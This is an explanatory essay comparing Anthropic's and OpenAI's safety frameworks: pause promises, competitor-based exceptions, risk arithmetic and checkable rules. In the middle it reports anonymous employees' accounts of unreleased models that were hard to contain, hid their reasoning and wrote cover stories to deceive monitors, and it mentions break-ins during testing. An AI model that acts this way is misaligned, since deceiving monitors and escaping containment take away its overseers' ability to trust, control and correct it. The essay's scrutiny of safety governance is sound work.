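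Anthropic starts from weaker promises and adds to them when it has a clear lead or when competitors behave well. The added promises to delay cover only models past its threshold for automated research, so they don't apply to a model that is very good at hacking but below that threshold. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and that it could copy at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it has to publish its comparison with competitors. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

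This differs less from Anthropic's past policies than it seems to. Williams and Freund found that the first policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe that its promise to pause was firmer than it was.

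Anthropic's case for these clauses depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose two careful developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless one adds 5, for a total of 7. If one careful developer pauses, the total falls to 6. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the risk from the other two by more than 1 point, which could happen if customers move to the careless company or the field loses the careful company's safety research. But if the careful developer's own models add 4 points, its pause has to raise the risk from the others by more than 4 points to do net harm. The argument is therefore weakest when a company's own models are very dangerous, which is when the old promise to pause would have mattered most.

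OpenAI's clause has a related weakness, because small increases in risk can add up. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points, the total doubles to 2%, although each company could correctly say that its own release made little difference. The rule that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival slows this down, but both companies can still end up with weaker safeguards than either had at the start. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding the same transparency. They argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic proposed a testing law three months after they wrote this.

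Some of the companies' employees doubt that their leaders will resist the pressure. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills for an Axios report published on 24 November. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain. Some researchers had seen the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a cover story to deceive the monitors.

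Some of the employees think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models. There is also a debate about whether the companies should keep their best models internal and sell only products built with them. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

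OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson gave the example of delays to a recent model's early training to allow for more security.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the report how common these doubts are. But two dozen is a lot of people to risk talking, and they are worried about the executives who have the final say under both frameworks. The companies' replies don't address that worry. Anthropic is right that an internal model can do harm, as the break-ins during testing showed, but neither company pointed to anyone who could overrule an executive who wanted to release a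 model too soon.

### The case for fixed categories

The best defence of a fixed list is that outsiders can check whether a company followed it. OpenAI promised not to release a model rated High in biology without adequate safeguards against misuse, so a journalist can ask whether it ran the tests, what the scores were and which safeguards it added. If a company promises only to use good judgement, it can defend almost any decision afterwards. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

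A fixed rule also gives a developer more reason to resist pressure. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had deployed a model in breach of its old promise, it would have faced intense public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and justifies deployment anyway. California law strengthens this effect by requiring developers to comply with their published frameworks. A court can decide whether a company skipped a test it had promised, but it would struggle to decide whether the company gave too much weight to a new model's benefits.

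This defence holds only if the rules are clear and companies keep them. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what counts as "many" hardened systems. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause before ever having to act on it. A strict rule can also bias the findings, if crossing a threshold has such serious consequences that staff look for reasons to say a model hasn't crossed it.

Companies can also make parts of their wider judgement checkable. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability, and that it commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. OpenAI's dissent reports could also be checked. An auditor can find out whether anyone wrote one, how the training team answered it, and who let the run go ahead, though the auditor may not be able to tell whether senior leaders took the dissent seriously.
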